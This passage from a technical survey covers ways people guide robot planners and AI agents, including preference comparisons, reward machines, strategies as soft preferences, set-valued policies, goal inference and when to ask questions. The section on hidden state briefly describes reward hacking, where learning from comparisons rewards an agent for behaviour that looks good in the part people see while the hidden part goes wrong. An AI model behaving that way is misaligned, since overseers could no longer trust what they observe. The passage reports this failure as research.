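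Segments can also be too different to compare usefully. Suppose one clip shows the robot steering around a trolley near the start, and the other shows it arriving at the recipient's cell. Most people would probably pick the arrival, but the planner would learn nothing from that choice about how to steer around trolleys. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference with a simulated robot arm that opens a window. Labellers compared 20-step segments from an expert policy's runs and favoured those that started later. Since an expert makes few mistakes at any stage, the regret model would predict near indifference. The result fits better with people valuing where a segment ends, but the instructions may have contributed, because labellers were asked which segment was more beneficial for achieving the objective. To avoid such pairs, Luan and colleagues' program estimates how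 long the robot takes to get from one state to another and gives priority to pairs of segments that are close together in time.

### Revising traffic rules by comparing paths

Comparisons can also correct a specification that someone has already written. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020), 31 people wrote traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated factory. Each person drew between 10 and 38 rules on a map, marking roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. At first, the robot obeyed every rule, however long the detour.

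The program assumed that each person chooses the path with the lower cost

$$C(P) = t(P) + \sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(P),$$

where $t(P)$ is the travel time of path $P$ and $\phi_k(P)$ counts the stretches of the path affected by rule $k$. The weight $w_k$ is the number of seconds the person would give up to avoid breaking the rule on one stretch. (For following a road in the right direction, the weight is negative, because it counts as a reward.) Suppose a path through a forbidden loading area saves 40 seconds and breaks the rule on four stretches. If the person accepts it, the weight is at most 10 seconds. If they reject it, the weight is at least 10.

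Each comparison showed the best path so far and an alternative, with their durations and the rules they broke. The program chose alternatives that would be best under a different set of weights that still fitted the person's answers. It also picked the trip on which the alternative would save the most time, so the two paths tended to differ a lot in early comparisons and less in later ones. It stopped after 20 comparisons, or earlier if all the remaining weights led to the same paths. As with minimax regret, there was no need to find the exact weights once they no longer affected the plan.

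Thirty of the 31 people accepted at least one alternative, and people chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons. With the original rules, trips took an average of 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, this fell to 1.55 times, about 14% less. People who had written more rules were more likely to accept alternatives, which suggests that they hadn't foreseen how much the rules would slow the robot down.

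The study is good evidence that people will relax their own rules once they see the drawbacks, but weaker evidence that comparisons are the best way to revise them. Nearly half of the participants wanted to edit their rules directly during the comparisons, but no group in the study could do so. The program also started from the strictest reading of the rules, so most revisions were likely to save time. Participants' ratings of how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 throughout.

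Some answers were also hard to interpret. A few people rejected a path because it broke both an important rule and a minor one, although they would have accepted breaking only the minor one. The program could infer only that the two violations together outweighed the time saved. For four people, no set of weights could fit all their answers. They may have made mistakes or cared about something the formula leaves out.

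### Length, luck and what the camera misses

A full delivery takes at least 38 moves in the corner-to-corner example, and a person's preference for one run over another doesn't show which of those moves led to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that shorter segments reduce this problem. But they also cut off the outcome, so the person has to judge how the run would have continued, and the model the program uses to interpret the preference matters more. Before a robot has learned anything, both clips may show it moving at random, which gives the person little reason to prefer either.

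A single run can also reflect luck. Suppose a shortcut gains the robot some amount half the time and loses it 10 the other half, while the safe route earns 0. The shortcut is worth taking only if the gain is above 10. Knox and colleagues use a case like this to show what comparisons of outcomes can miss. Someone who judges each run by its result will prefer the lucky shortcut to the safe route, and the safe route to the unlucky shortcut, whether the gain is 9 or 11, so their answers don't show whether the robot should take the shortcut. Someone who judges the decision instead would prefer even the unlucky shortcut to the safe route if the gain were 11, but they would need to know the odds, which a clip doesn't show.

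The two corner-to-corner delivery policies, one that never charges and one that always stops at the dock, show how easily this could mislead someone. If a person sees one run of each, both robots will arrive in about 65% of cases, and the one that skipped the dock will usually be faster. Someone judging only those two runs can reasonably prefer the faster delivery. That preference becomes an error if the program treats it as approval of skipping the dock, or if the person never sees a run that ends with a flat battery.

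People also can't compare things that are hidden from them. A video of the delivery robot may not show its battery level, so arriving with one level left looks the same as arriving with eight. Worse, according to earlier work that Marklund and Van Roy cite, learning from such comparisons can reward an agent for behaviour that looks good in the part people see while the hidden part goes wrong. More comparisons of the same kind of video wouldn't correct this.

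### Disagreement and error in recent data

Much of the research on choosing pairs uses simulated labellers who always prefer the segment with the higher reward, but real people don't always do so. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that, in one kind of comparison, most of its five volunteers preferred the lower-scoring segment because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both scores. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found labels from a crowd of real people hard to learn from, and suggests that different people may have wanted different things.

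Recent measurements of how much people agree mostly come from related tasks. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety labelled 50 unsafe trajectories of AI agents. They matched the benchmark's final labels 80% to 88% of the time on the type of harm, but 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. The students chose categories rather than comparing pairs, but someone comparing two flawed runs may also have to work out what went wrong in each.

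*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of text from two datasets used in language model research. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency was not just noise that averages out. This figure may not carry over to trajectories, because judging text about contested values is probably harder than judging which robot took the better route.

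Their argument does apply to the logistic formula, however. The formula treats a 73% preference as a score difference of 1, whatever the reason for the inconsistency. The person may find the two runs nearly equal, or may have no real opinion and be influenced by the order of the clips. Repeating some pairs on another day, with the clips swapped, would help distinguish these cases. Many studies don't let people say they have no preference. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot videos for each of two tasks and had to pick one video from each pair. Its method still learned a door-opening task better than most competing methods did from the same answers, so forced choices can be useful, but the answers didn't show which choices were guesses.

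## Subgoals, partial strategies and other incomplete guidance

Comparisons show a program which of two finished runs a person prefers. The person often also knows something about how to do the task, for example that the robot has to collect the parcel from the mailroom first, or that it can ignore everything beyond the wall. Such guidance specifies much less than a policy or a reward function. It can greatly reduce the planner's computation, but it can also rule out the best plan.

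### Subgoals and task hierarchies

The simplest incomplete guidance is an ordered list of places to reach. People already split their own trips this way, which shortens their search for a route, so such a list should be easy to write. It shortens the planner's search too.

A task hierarchy lists ways to break a task into smaller ones, called *methods*, each with conditions for when it applies. *Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of building a house, which breaks into building the foundation, walls and roof. Building the foundation breaks into digging, laying reinforcement bars and pouring concrete. The planner keeps choosing methods until only basic actions remain. A person can give advice at any level, such as how deep to dig or how the foundation should relate to the height of the house.

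The planner considers only plans that its methods can produce. Suppose the robot can carry two parcels, and two recipients sit in neighbouring cells, 20 and 21 moves from the mailroom. If the only method is "collect a parcel, take it to its recipient, repeat", the robot needs 20 + 20 + 21 = 61 moves, although carrying both parcels at once would take 21.

### Asking for advice during planning

People find it hard to write useful advice in advance because they don't know which choices the planner will face. Das and colleagues' planner asks for advice as it goes:

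1. For each method it could use next, it simulates a few steps. The method scores higher if the resulting plan is short and leaves few goals unmet.
2. It adds a point for each earlier piece of advice in favour of the method and subtracts a point for each piece against it.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities, $p(m) = e^{C(m)} / \sum_x e^{C(x)}$, where $C(m)$ is the score of method $m$.
4. If the entropy of these probabilities is above 0.5, it asks the person which methods to prefer or avoid, and scores them again.
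5. It tries the most probable method first and returns to the others if that one leads nowhere.

If two methods score equally, each has a probability of 0.5. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69, so the planner asks the person. If the person favours one method and opposes the other, the scores differ by two points, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy falls to 0.37. The person can also state a general preference, such as putting blocks on the table whenever it has space, which may settle later choices too.

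The researchers tried this on 190 problems in 12 domains, with ten minutes per problem. In every domain, the planner solved more problems this way than with advice given in advance, questions at random moments or no advice, and its plans were the shortest on average. When a piece of advice applied, it changed the planner's decision 87% of the time if the planner had asked for it and 77% if the person had given it in advance.

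Das and colleagues played the expert themselves, so their results show that timing matters when the advice is good but don't show that ordinary users could answer the questions. The planner also asks for advice only when its scores for the methods are close, so it won't ask if a few simulated steps make a bad method look clearly best.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, propose writing a reward function as a small automaton that can include sequences, loops and conditions. As *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) defines it, the person supplies a few machine states, the events that matter, a rule for moving between the states and a reward for each move. Leaving the battery aside, a machine for the delivery robot could be:

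| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Robot reaches the mailroom | Has parcel | 20 |
| Has parcel | Robot reaches the recipient | Done | 100 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | 0 |

A reward machine resembles the automaton that a planner builds from a temporal formula, except that the person also decides the reward for each stage. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that temporal logic for finite runs can.

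The machine gives the reward for reaching the mailroom only once, so the robot gains nothing by leaving and coming back. A learning algorithm with access to the machine can also learn more from each move. If the robot passes the recipient's cell without a parcel, the algorithm can infer that arriving with one would have earned a reward of 100. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that using this structure led to better policies from less experience.

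Rewarding stages can still change which policy is best. Suppose one policy always reaches the mailroom but delivers in 60% of runs, while another reaches the mailroom in 70% of runs and delivers in 65%. If only delivery is rewarded, their expected rewards are 60 and 65. With the table's rewards, they are 80 and 79, so the planner picks the policy that delivers less often.

Language models can now write these machines. *ARM-FM* (2025) turns a written task and an image into a machine that rewards steps such as collecting keys and opening doors. In *RM-VLM* (2026), a language model lists the relevant events, builds a small machine for each part of the task and combines them. A vision model then marks when each event happens in recorded runs, sometimes incorrectly. If it mistook the copy room for the mailroom, the machine would switch to "has parcel" too early and the robot could learn to arrive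 empty-handed. Someone checking the machine would not find this error, because it is in the vision model's labels.

### Strategies as advice the planner can override

In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users’ High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah (2017) tested whether strategies people described in their own words could help a planner. Thirty-six people, mostly students, each solved two standard planning problems, one about routing aircraft and one about assigning observations to satellites. They had 30 minutes per problem and spent about six of those minutes on strategy. Twelve people worked on versions where only the number of actions counted, twelve on versions with quantities such as fuel, and twelve on versions where timing mattered.

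One person's strategy was to have all the passengers meet in one city. Two experimenters translated such strategies by hand into a formal planning language, at about three minutes per strategy. They translated 53 of the 72. The others, such as "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague. Fifteen of the 53 required new variables in the model, such as a count of how often the satellites had calibrated their instruments.

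The planner could ignore a strategy at a price. It minimised

$$\sum_i c(a_i) + \sum_{p\ \text{violated}} \lambda(p),$$

where $c(a_i)$ is the cost of an action and $\lambda(p)$ is the penalty for violating preference $p$. The penalties for each strategy added up to 20% of the problem's estimated cost. The researchers then compared the plans on the original costs, without penalties:

| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People's own plans |
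|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, number of actions | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 |
| Aircraft, quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 |
| Aircraft, timing | 806 | 707 | 656 |
| Satellites, number of actions | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Satellites, quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 |
| Satellites, timing | 51 | 46 | 40.3 |

The strategies significantly reduced costs in the four problems with quantities or timing. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average for those four problems, but the average across all six is about 8%. The study didn't test arbitrary advice, so part of the gain could come from simply pushing the search in a new direction.

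In five of the six problems, people's own plans were still better than the ones the planner produced using people's strategies. For the aircraft problem with quantities, the strategies closed only 23% of the gap in plan quality between the planner and the people. People apparently left much of what they knew about these problems out of the strategies they wrote down.

In the first satellite problem, the planner had already found the best possible plan, and six of the ten strategies led it to a worse one. Kim and colleagues treated strategies as preferences because a poor strategy imposed as a strict constraint could leave the planner with no valid plan. *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming* explains that a plan must satisfy its goals but may fail to satisfy preferences. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026) also uses preferences to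 order software updates. It lets a plan break a preferred order but penalizes it for doing so.

Suppose someone tells the delivery robot to avoid a ramp. The route over the ramp takes 20 moves and the other route takes 28. With a penalty equal to 10 moves, the ramp route counts as 30, so the robot avoids it. If crates lengthen the other route to 40 moves, the robot takes the ramp. Under a strict constraint, it would make the 40-move trip, and if the crates blocked the way, it would never deliver. The penalty is better if the ramp is merely unpleasant for people nearby, but not if the robot might fall on someone, because a planner will choose the ramp despite any finite penalty when the other route is long enough.

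A penalty is another exchange rate that the person has to set. Kim and colleagues varied their penalty from 1% to 50% of the estimated cost with little effect, probably because most of the strategies were helpful. The size would matter more for advice that conflicts with the planner's objective. *Select-to-Act* (2026) avoids setting a penalty by training a selector to choose which written instruction to follow for the next stretch of a task. The selector learns from the rewards that follow its choices.

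### Choosing which features matter

A person can also tell the planner which parts of the state to ignore. Leaving out the door halves the delivery robot's 8,000 states, while leaving out the battery instead reduces them to 800. Ignoring the door does no harm if the whole trip is on one side of the wall. Ignoring the battery is much worse, because a robot on a dock could no longer distinguish a full battery from a nearly empty one. A deterministic policy without memory would then have to either leave at once or stay forever.

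*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory on when it is safe to group states. The strictest standard groups states only if they have the same rewards and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. A looser one requires only equal action values, and a still looser one requires only that the policy choose the same action. Looser standards allow larger groups, but the groups are more likely to fail when the task changes. Under the loosest standard, the planner can treat two cells as one if the robot should go east from both. If the recipient then moves to a desk between them, the robot has to go east from one and west from the other, so the planner can no longer group them.

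People can convey what matters by describing example states. In *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (2025), people wrote 200 to 300 short descriptions of states, such as "the block is near the target location". A program learned to describe other states in the same way, and training favoured descriptions that led to better performance. Details that nobody mentions can easily be lost. If no description mentions wet floors, the planner may treat a wet corridor and a dry one as identical.

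Chittepu and colleagues have a language model search for programs that select what an AI agent remembers during a task. After each step, the program updates a short record and discards the rest of the history. The goal is to keep the record short and the agent's success rate close to its rate with the full history. On ten types of task from two benchmarks, the programs cut the agent's average input by up to 71% on one benchmark and 57% on the other. The success rate changed by +1.7 percentage points (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3), so they found no evidence of harm. People can read the programs to see what they keep. However, the average success rate can hide rare failures, as it can with small decision trees.

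### Leaving the final choice to a person

The person carrying out a policy sometimes knows things the planner doesn't, such as which side effects a patient would rather avoid. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Fard and Pineau (2011) therefore have the planner offer a set of actions in each state. Later work calls this a set-valued policy. Unlike a stochastic policy, it gives no probabilities and leaves the choice to the user.

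The planner guarantees a result even if the user always picks the worst action on offer. If $\Pi(s)$ is the set for state $s$, the worst-case value is

$$V^{\Pi}(s) = \min_{a \in \Pi(s)} \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\Pi}(s') \Big],$$

leaving out the discount factor. The policy must satisfy $V^{\Pi}(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V^{*}(s)$ in every state. Here ε is a share of the best value and not a fixed number of points.

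*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) explains that small losses can add up when a planner offers every action that is nearly optimal in its own state. Suppose a delivery is worth 100, and at each of ten junctions the user can take a scenic turn that lowers that value by 4. With ε at 0.05, each turn is acceptable on its own because 96 is above the threshold of 95, but a user who takes all ten ends up with 60. To guarantee a total of at least 95, the planner can offer the scenic turn at only one junction, and it has to choose which.

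Fard and Pineau's search for the policy with the most options works as follows:

1. Find the best achievable value in every state.
2. Start with the actions that stay within the limit even if everything afterwards goes as badly as the limit allows.
3. Add an action to one state and recompute the worst case. To do this, reverse the sign of the rewards and have an ordinary planner find the best policy among the offered actions.
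4. If the worst case breaks the limit, abandon every policy that includes this combination, since adding options can never improve the worst case.
5. Keep the policy that offers the most actions in total.

The search time grows exponentially, so the method suits problems with a few hundred state-action pairs, far fewer than the delivery robot's 40,000. In a depression treatment problem with 304 pairs, built from a trial with over 4,000 patients, the search took 1.4 seconds with no allowed loss and 118.7 seconds with an ε of 0.02. For patients with the mildest symptoms in the second step of treatment, raising ε to 0.02 increased the number of options from one to four.

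Fard and Pineau tested the idea on people with a web game. Players had ten clicks to visit as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. Some players saw highlighted words from a set-valued policy with an ε of 0.1. Each group had between 67 and 123 people, and the numbers below are average hits:

| Target word | Computer alone | Person alone | Person with hints | p-value for hints |
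|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

People with hints did better than either the computer or people alone, though not significantly for "animal", where the computer was weak. The experiment used seven words, but three of them had too little data. The highlighted words were only hints, so the worst-case guarantee didn't cover players who clicked on something else.

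*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that limits which actions people can choose. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire by choosing which burning tile to put out. An AI agent scored the tiles, and the system allowed only those within a set margin of the highest-scoring tile. With the margin that worked best, about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, people's average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than the agent's own. The researchers chose this margin from 45 after seeing the results, so the small gain over the agent may be somewhat overstated. Their method sets the margin by testing people and gives no worst-case guarantee.

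Tang and colleagues developed a way to learn set-valued policies from data and applied it to the records of 20,940 sepsis patients. With an allowed loss of 5%, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment. For some states, the set included both very high doses and no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients may have been so ill that the choice made little difference to survival, the only outcome the reward measured. A doctor would still see a big difference between a very high dose and no treatment. The proof that the method converges covers only problems that never return to an earlier state and have no negative rewards.

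### Turning people's moves into a policy

People can also guide a planner by playing. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent that has to cross a grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles but sees only the eight cells around it. Planning is much harder when the agent can't see the full state, because it has to consider every position it might be in. Their method replaces that calculation with a person's judgment:

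1. A person steers the agent through randomly generated grids, with a map of the fixed obstacles and the same limited view of nearby ones.
2. A program counts which move the person makes for each view, and pools similar cases, such as moving away from an obstacle on the left or on the right.
3. It turns the counts into a stochastic policy. If the person goes left in seven out of ten similar cases, the policy does so with probability 0.7.
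4. A model checker, a program that tests a system against a specification, computes the policy's exact probability of reaching the goal safely on the grid of interest.
5. If the probability is too low, the checker identifies the critical states. The person plays from those positions, and the program gives their new choices more weight.

The weight depends on how badly the policy is doing. Suppose the policy picks each of four moves with probability 0.25, and its chance of success from that view is also 0.25. The program then multiplies the weight of the person's chosen move by four, which raises its probability to 0.57.

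On a 4-by-4 grid, the first policy reached the goal safely with probability 0.129. Three rounds of corrections raised this to 0.521, 0.721 and then 0.799, and a fourth brought no improvement. The final policy would still fall short of the 90% requirement that Carr and colleagues use as an example. In another test on a 4-by-4 grid, the initial policy succeeded with probability 0.503 if the person had practised on 4-by-4 grids, but 0.311 if they had practised on 10-by-10 grids.

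The method handled larger grids than two existing solvers on a computer with 4 GB of memory:

| Grid | People's moves plus checking | PRISM-POMDP | Point-based solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 44 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 4 × 4 | 122 s | 5 s | 2,431 s |
| 5 × 5 | 175 s | 214 s | Out of memory |
| 6 × 6 | 314 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 10 × 10 | 1,668 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| 11 × 11 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

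The comparison is a little unfair to the solvers because they search for a good policy, while the checker only evaluates the one it receives. The 10-by-10 grid has 44,794 states, more than five times as many as the delivery robot's floor.

Carr and colleagues calculate that 1,060 recorded moves are enough to estimate the person's choices to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, and that pooling similar cases reduces this to 265. But their formula applies to a single probability, and the agent can have 256 different views. 265 moves is about one per view before pooling, so many of the policy's probabilities must be rough. The check in step 4 makes this less dangerous because, if the model of the grid is accurate, a poor player's policy will fail it. The person doesn't have to read the policy or write a formula to find out.

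## Inferring unstated goals and deciding when to ask

A person's actions can also show a planner what they are trying to achieve. If someone carrying a parcel walks towards the mailroom, a robot might open the door for them without being told to. To infer the person's goal, the robot has to assume that people act roughly sensibly, because someone who moved at random would reveal nothing about their goal. When the evidence is weak, the robot can ask, but questions take up the person's time.

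### Two goals and one move

Suppose a person on the delivery robot's floor is heading either due east to the mailroom or due north to the kitchen. The robot initially gives each destination a probability of 0.5. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) assume that a person takes the best action for their goal with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random from all actions, including the best one. With four directions and $q = 0.9$, the person moves in the best direction with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025.

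The person moves east. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{mailroom} \mid \text{east}) = \frac{0.925 \times 0.5}{0.925 \times 0.5 + 0.025 \times 0.5} \approx 0.97.$$

If the robot had started out 90% sure of the kitchen, the same move would raise the probability of the mailroom to only 80%. With a more erratic person ($q = 0.6$) and even starting odds, that probability would reach 87.5%.

### Instructions that leave things out

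The same rule works for what people say. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has been putting books in a box and asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A book and the room's only coat are on the sofa, and there are more books elsewhere. The person's earlier actions suggest they want the book. The wording does too, because someone who wanted the coat could have asked for "the coat".

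Their system first predicts which task the person wants done and then plans the actions. They tested it in a simulated household described in text, using instructions with four levels of ambiguity. Level 1 instructions are clear. Understanding a level 2 instruction requires knowing the person's earlier moves, and level 3 also requires reasoning about their choice of words. At level 4, the available information doesn't settle what the person wants. The table gives success rates.

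| Level | People | GPT-4 Turbo, detailed prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, infers task first | Small trained model | Small trained model, infers task first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 25% | 36% | 55% | 74% |
| 3 | 40% | 13% | 18% | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% | 17% | 38% | 43% |

Inferring the task first helped almost everywhere. The small model beat people at levels 3 and 4, probably because it had learned from training examples what the benchmark's simulated person tends to want. GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now, wasn't trained this way and had only a prompt with some information about the possible goals and a few examples. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as fetching a radish for someone making soup when that wasn't among the benchmark's goals. The small model's advantage therefore may not carry over to a real household, where people have habits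 that weren't in its training examples.

### Goals that change

People also move on to new goals. In the model by Lin and colleagues, a person and an AI agent share nine subtasks on a grid. After each of the person's moves, the agent updates its probabilities for which subtask the person is pursuing. When the person finishes a subtask, the agent simulates where they would probably go next. It mixes that forecast with equal probabilities for the remaining subtasks, since people don't always choose the most efficient one. The model doesn't cover someone who changes their mind halfway through a subtask.

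Each subtask added 100 points and each step subtracted 2. With simulated people, the agent averaged 775.21 points when it inferred the person's goal, 776.07 when it was told the goal and 773.42 when it had no information about it. Inferring the goal therefore raised the average by less than the 2 points lost in a single step. It raised the scores of two simpler planners by about nine or ten points, so the main agent had apparently learned to do well whatever the person was doing. The test shows that the method works but gives little reason to use it on this task.

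### Assistance games

In these examples the person acts as if the robot weren't learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the two as players in what is now called an assistance game. The person knows the reward function, while the robot has only a probability for each possible one. Both see the state, act, and observe each other's actions. Both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

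In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

- A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, and 0.75 on average, so it makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8.
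- A person who is teaching makes one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person gives up 0.04 to gain 3.2. Efficient behaviour can therefore be a poor demonstration, and a robot that assumes people are always efficient will misread someone who is trying to teach it. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person waits instead of picking up an ingredient, because picking one up would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

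Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about the reward, so the robot doesn't need to remember the whole history. This turns the game into a single-agent planning problem with hidden information, which is easier but can still be very hard.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that people who use their actions purely as signals can help a robot learn as well as possible, but the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets the signals differently from how people meant them. The thesis also shows that uncertainty about the reward gives a robot a reason to seek supervision. However, a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

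### When a question is worth its cost

A question is useful only if the answer could change the plan. Let $U(\pi, g)$ be the value of plan $\pi$ when the person's goal is $g$. Without asking, the robot has to pick one plan for all the possible goals, and the best it can expect is $\max_\pi \sum_g P(g)\,U(\pi,g)$. If a truthful answer would reveal the goal, the robot can wait for it and pick the best plan for that goal. The value of the question is the difference:

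$$\sum_g P(g)\,\max_\pi U(\pi,g) \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_g P(g)\,U(\pi,g).$$

The expected value of asking a person a question is never negative, since the robot could always ignore the answer. The robot should ask if that value outweighs the disruption of interrupting the person.

Suppose someone asks a robot to make a delivery in the fewest moves. The shortest route takes 12 moves but crosses a meeting room, and the way around takes 20. With probability $p$, the person minds the robot crossing the room and considers it as bad as 30 extra moves. Otherwise, they don't mind. On average, crossing is as bad as $12 + 30p$ moves, while going around always takes 20. If the robot asks first and crosses only if the person doesn't mind, it takes $12 + 8p$ moves on average.

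| Probability that the person minds | Plan without asking | Cost without asking | Cost after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Cross | 13.5 | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | Cross | 19.5 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 0.50 | Go around | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.90 | Go around | 20 | 19.2 | 0.8 |

If answering is as much trouble to the person as three extra moves, the robot should ask when $p$ is between about 0.14 and 0.62. Asking is most useful when $p$ is about 0.27, where the two routes are equally good, even though the robot is most uncertain about the person at 0.5.

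If the robot in the example will make the trip ten times, one answer is worth ten times as much, so it should ask even at 0.05. If the person answers correctly only 90% of the time, the value of an answer at 0.5 falls from 4 to 2.5, and asking is no longer worthwhile. The calculation also requires a probability for each goal. Regan and Boutilier avoid this requirement by choosing questions that reduce the worst-case regret.

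### Telling wants from mistakes

Suppose someone steering the delivery robot remotely keeps skipping the dock, and the battery goes flat in a third of the runs. They may care more about speed than reliability, or they may want reliable delivery and misjudge the battery. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that watching them can never show which explanation is right.

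A person's behaviour can be modelled as a reward function $R$ and a planning process $p$ that turns what the person wants into actions. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function fits this policy, because some planning process would produce it from that function. For example, the process could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

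Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and always does what pays most at once.
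- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does what pays least.

Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, and each of these three needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of that behaviour. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which biases the person has and how strong they are. Reversing both the wants and the planning process in a sensible explanation gives another explanation of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish a driver who wants parcels delivered from one who wants them stranded and always works against their own wishes.

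Some steps of this argument are better supported than others. The proof that any reward function fits takes one line, but the claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest. But in any reasonable language, the reversed explanation remains a problem even if the conjecture is false.

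Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about how people's wants relate to their behaviour. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. For example, the observer could assume that people choose well when the consequences are immediate and obvious, learn what the driver wants from these easy decisions, and use that to identify mistakes in harder ones. Earlier researchers cited in the paper assume that people have particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and infer the strength of those biases together with the person's preferences.

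Asking the driver also relies on an assumption, because an answer is behaviour too. Someone who says they want reliable delivery could have a planning process that makes them say the opposite of what they want. The assumption that people mostly say what they mean rules this out, and few people would object to it.

An assumption that is nearly right may be the bigger danger in practice. Lin and colleagues' model of random mistakes treats each mistake as independent of the others. If someone habitually takes a longer route to the kitchen through an eastern corridor, each step east multiplies the odds in favour of the mailroom by 37 (0.925 ÷ 0.025), so after three steps the robot would be over 99.99% sure of the wrong goal.

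### Finding goals missing from a planning problem

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can work out goals that a person forgot to state. In their motivating example, a customer asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to pay by credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the customer's current account and triggers overdraft fees.

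The test used 500 formal planning problems from five standard domains. In each, the researchers removed one to five goals from the robot's list and gave the person false beliefs about the starting situation. The model saw the robot's problem, the person's version of it without the missing goals, and the plan the person expected, then had to list all the person's goals. In a second experiment, the model first asked questions, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered as the person. The table shows how often the model's list included every goal and nothing else, with the final request worded the same way in both experiments.

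| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped Gemma a lot in Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, but made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. With a second wording, Gemma improved in all five domains and Qwen in three. Mistral-Small-24B rose from 3% to 7% in Blocksworld, but many of its other runs and many of Llama-3.3-70B's did not finish.

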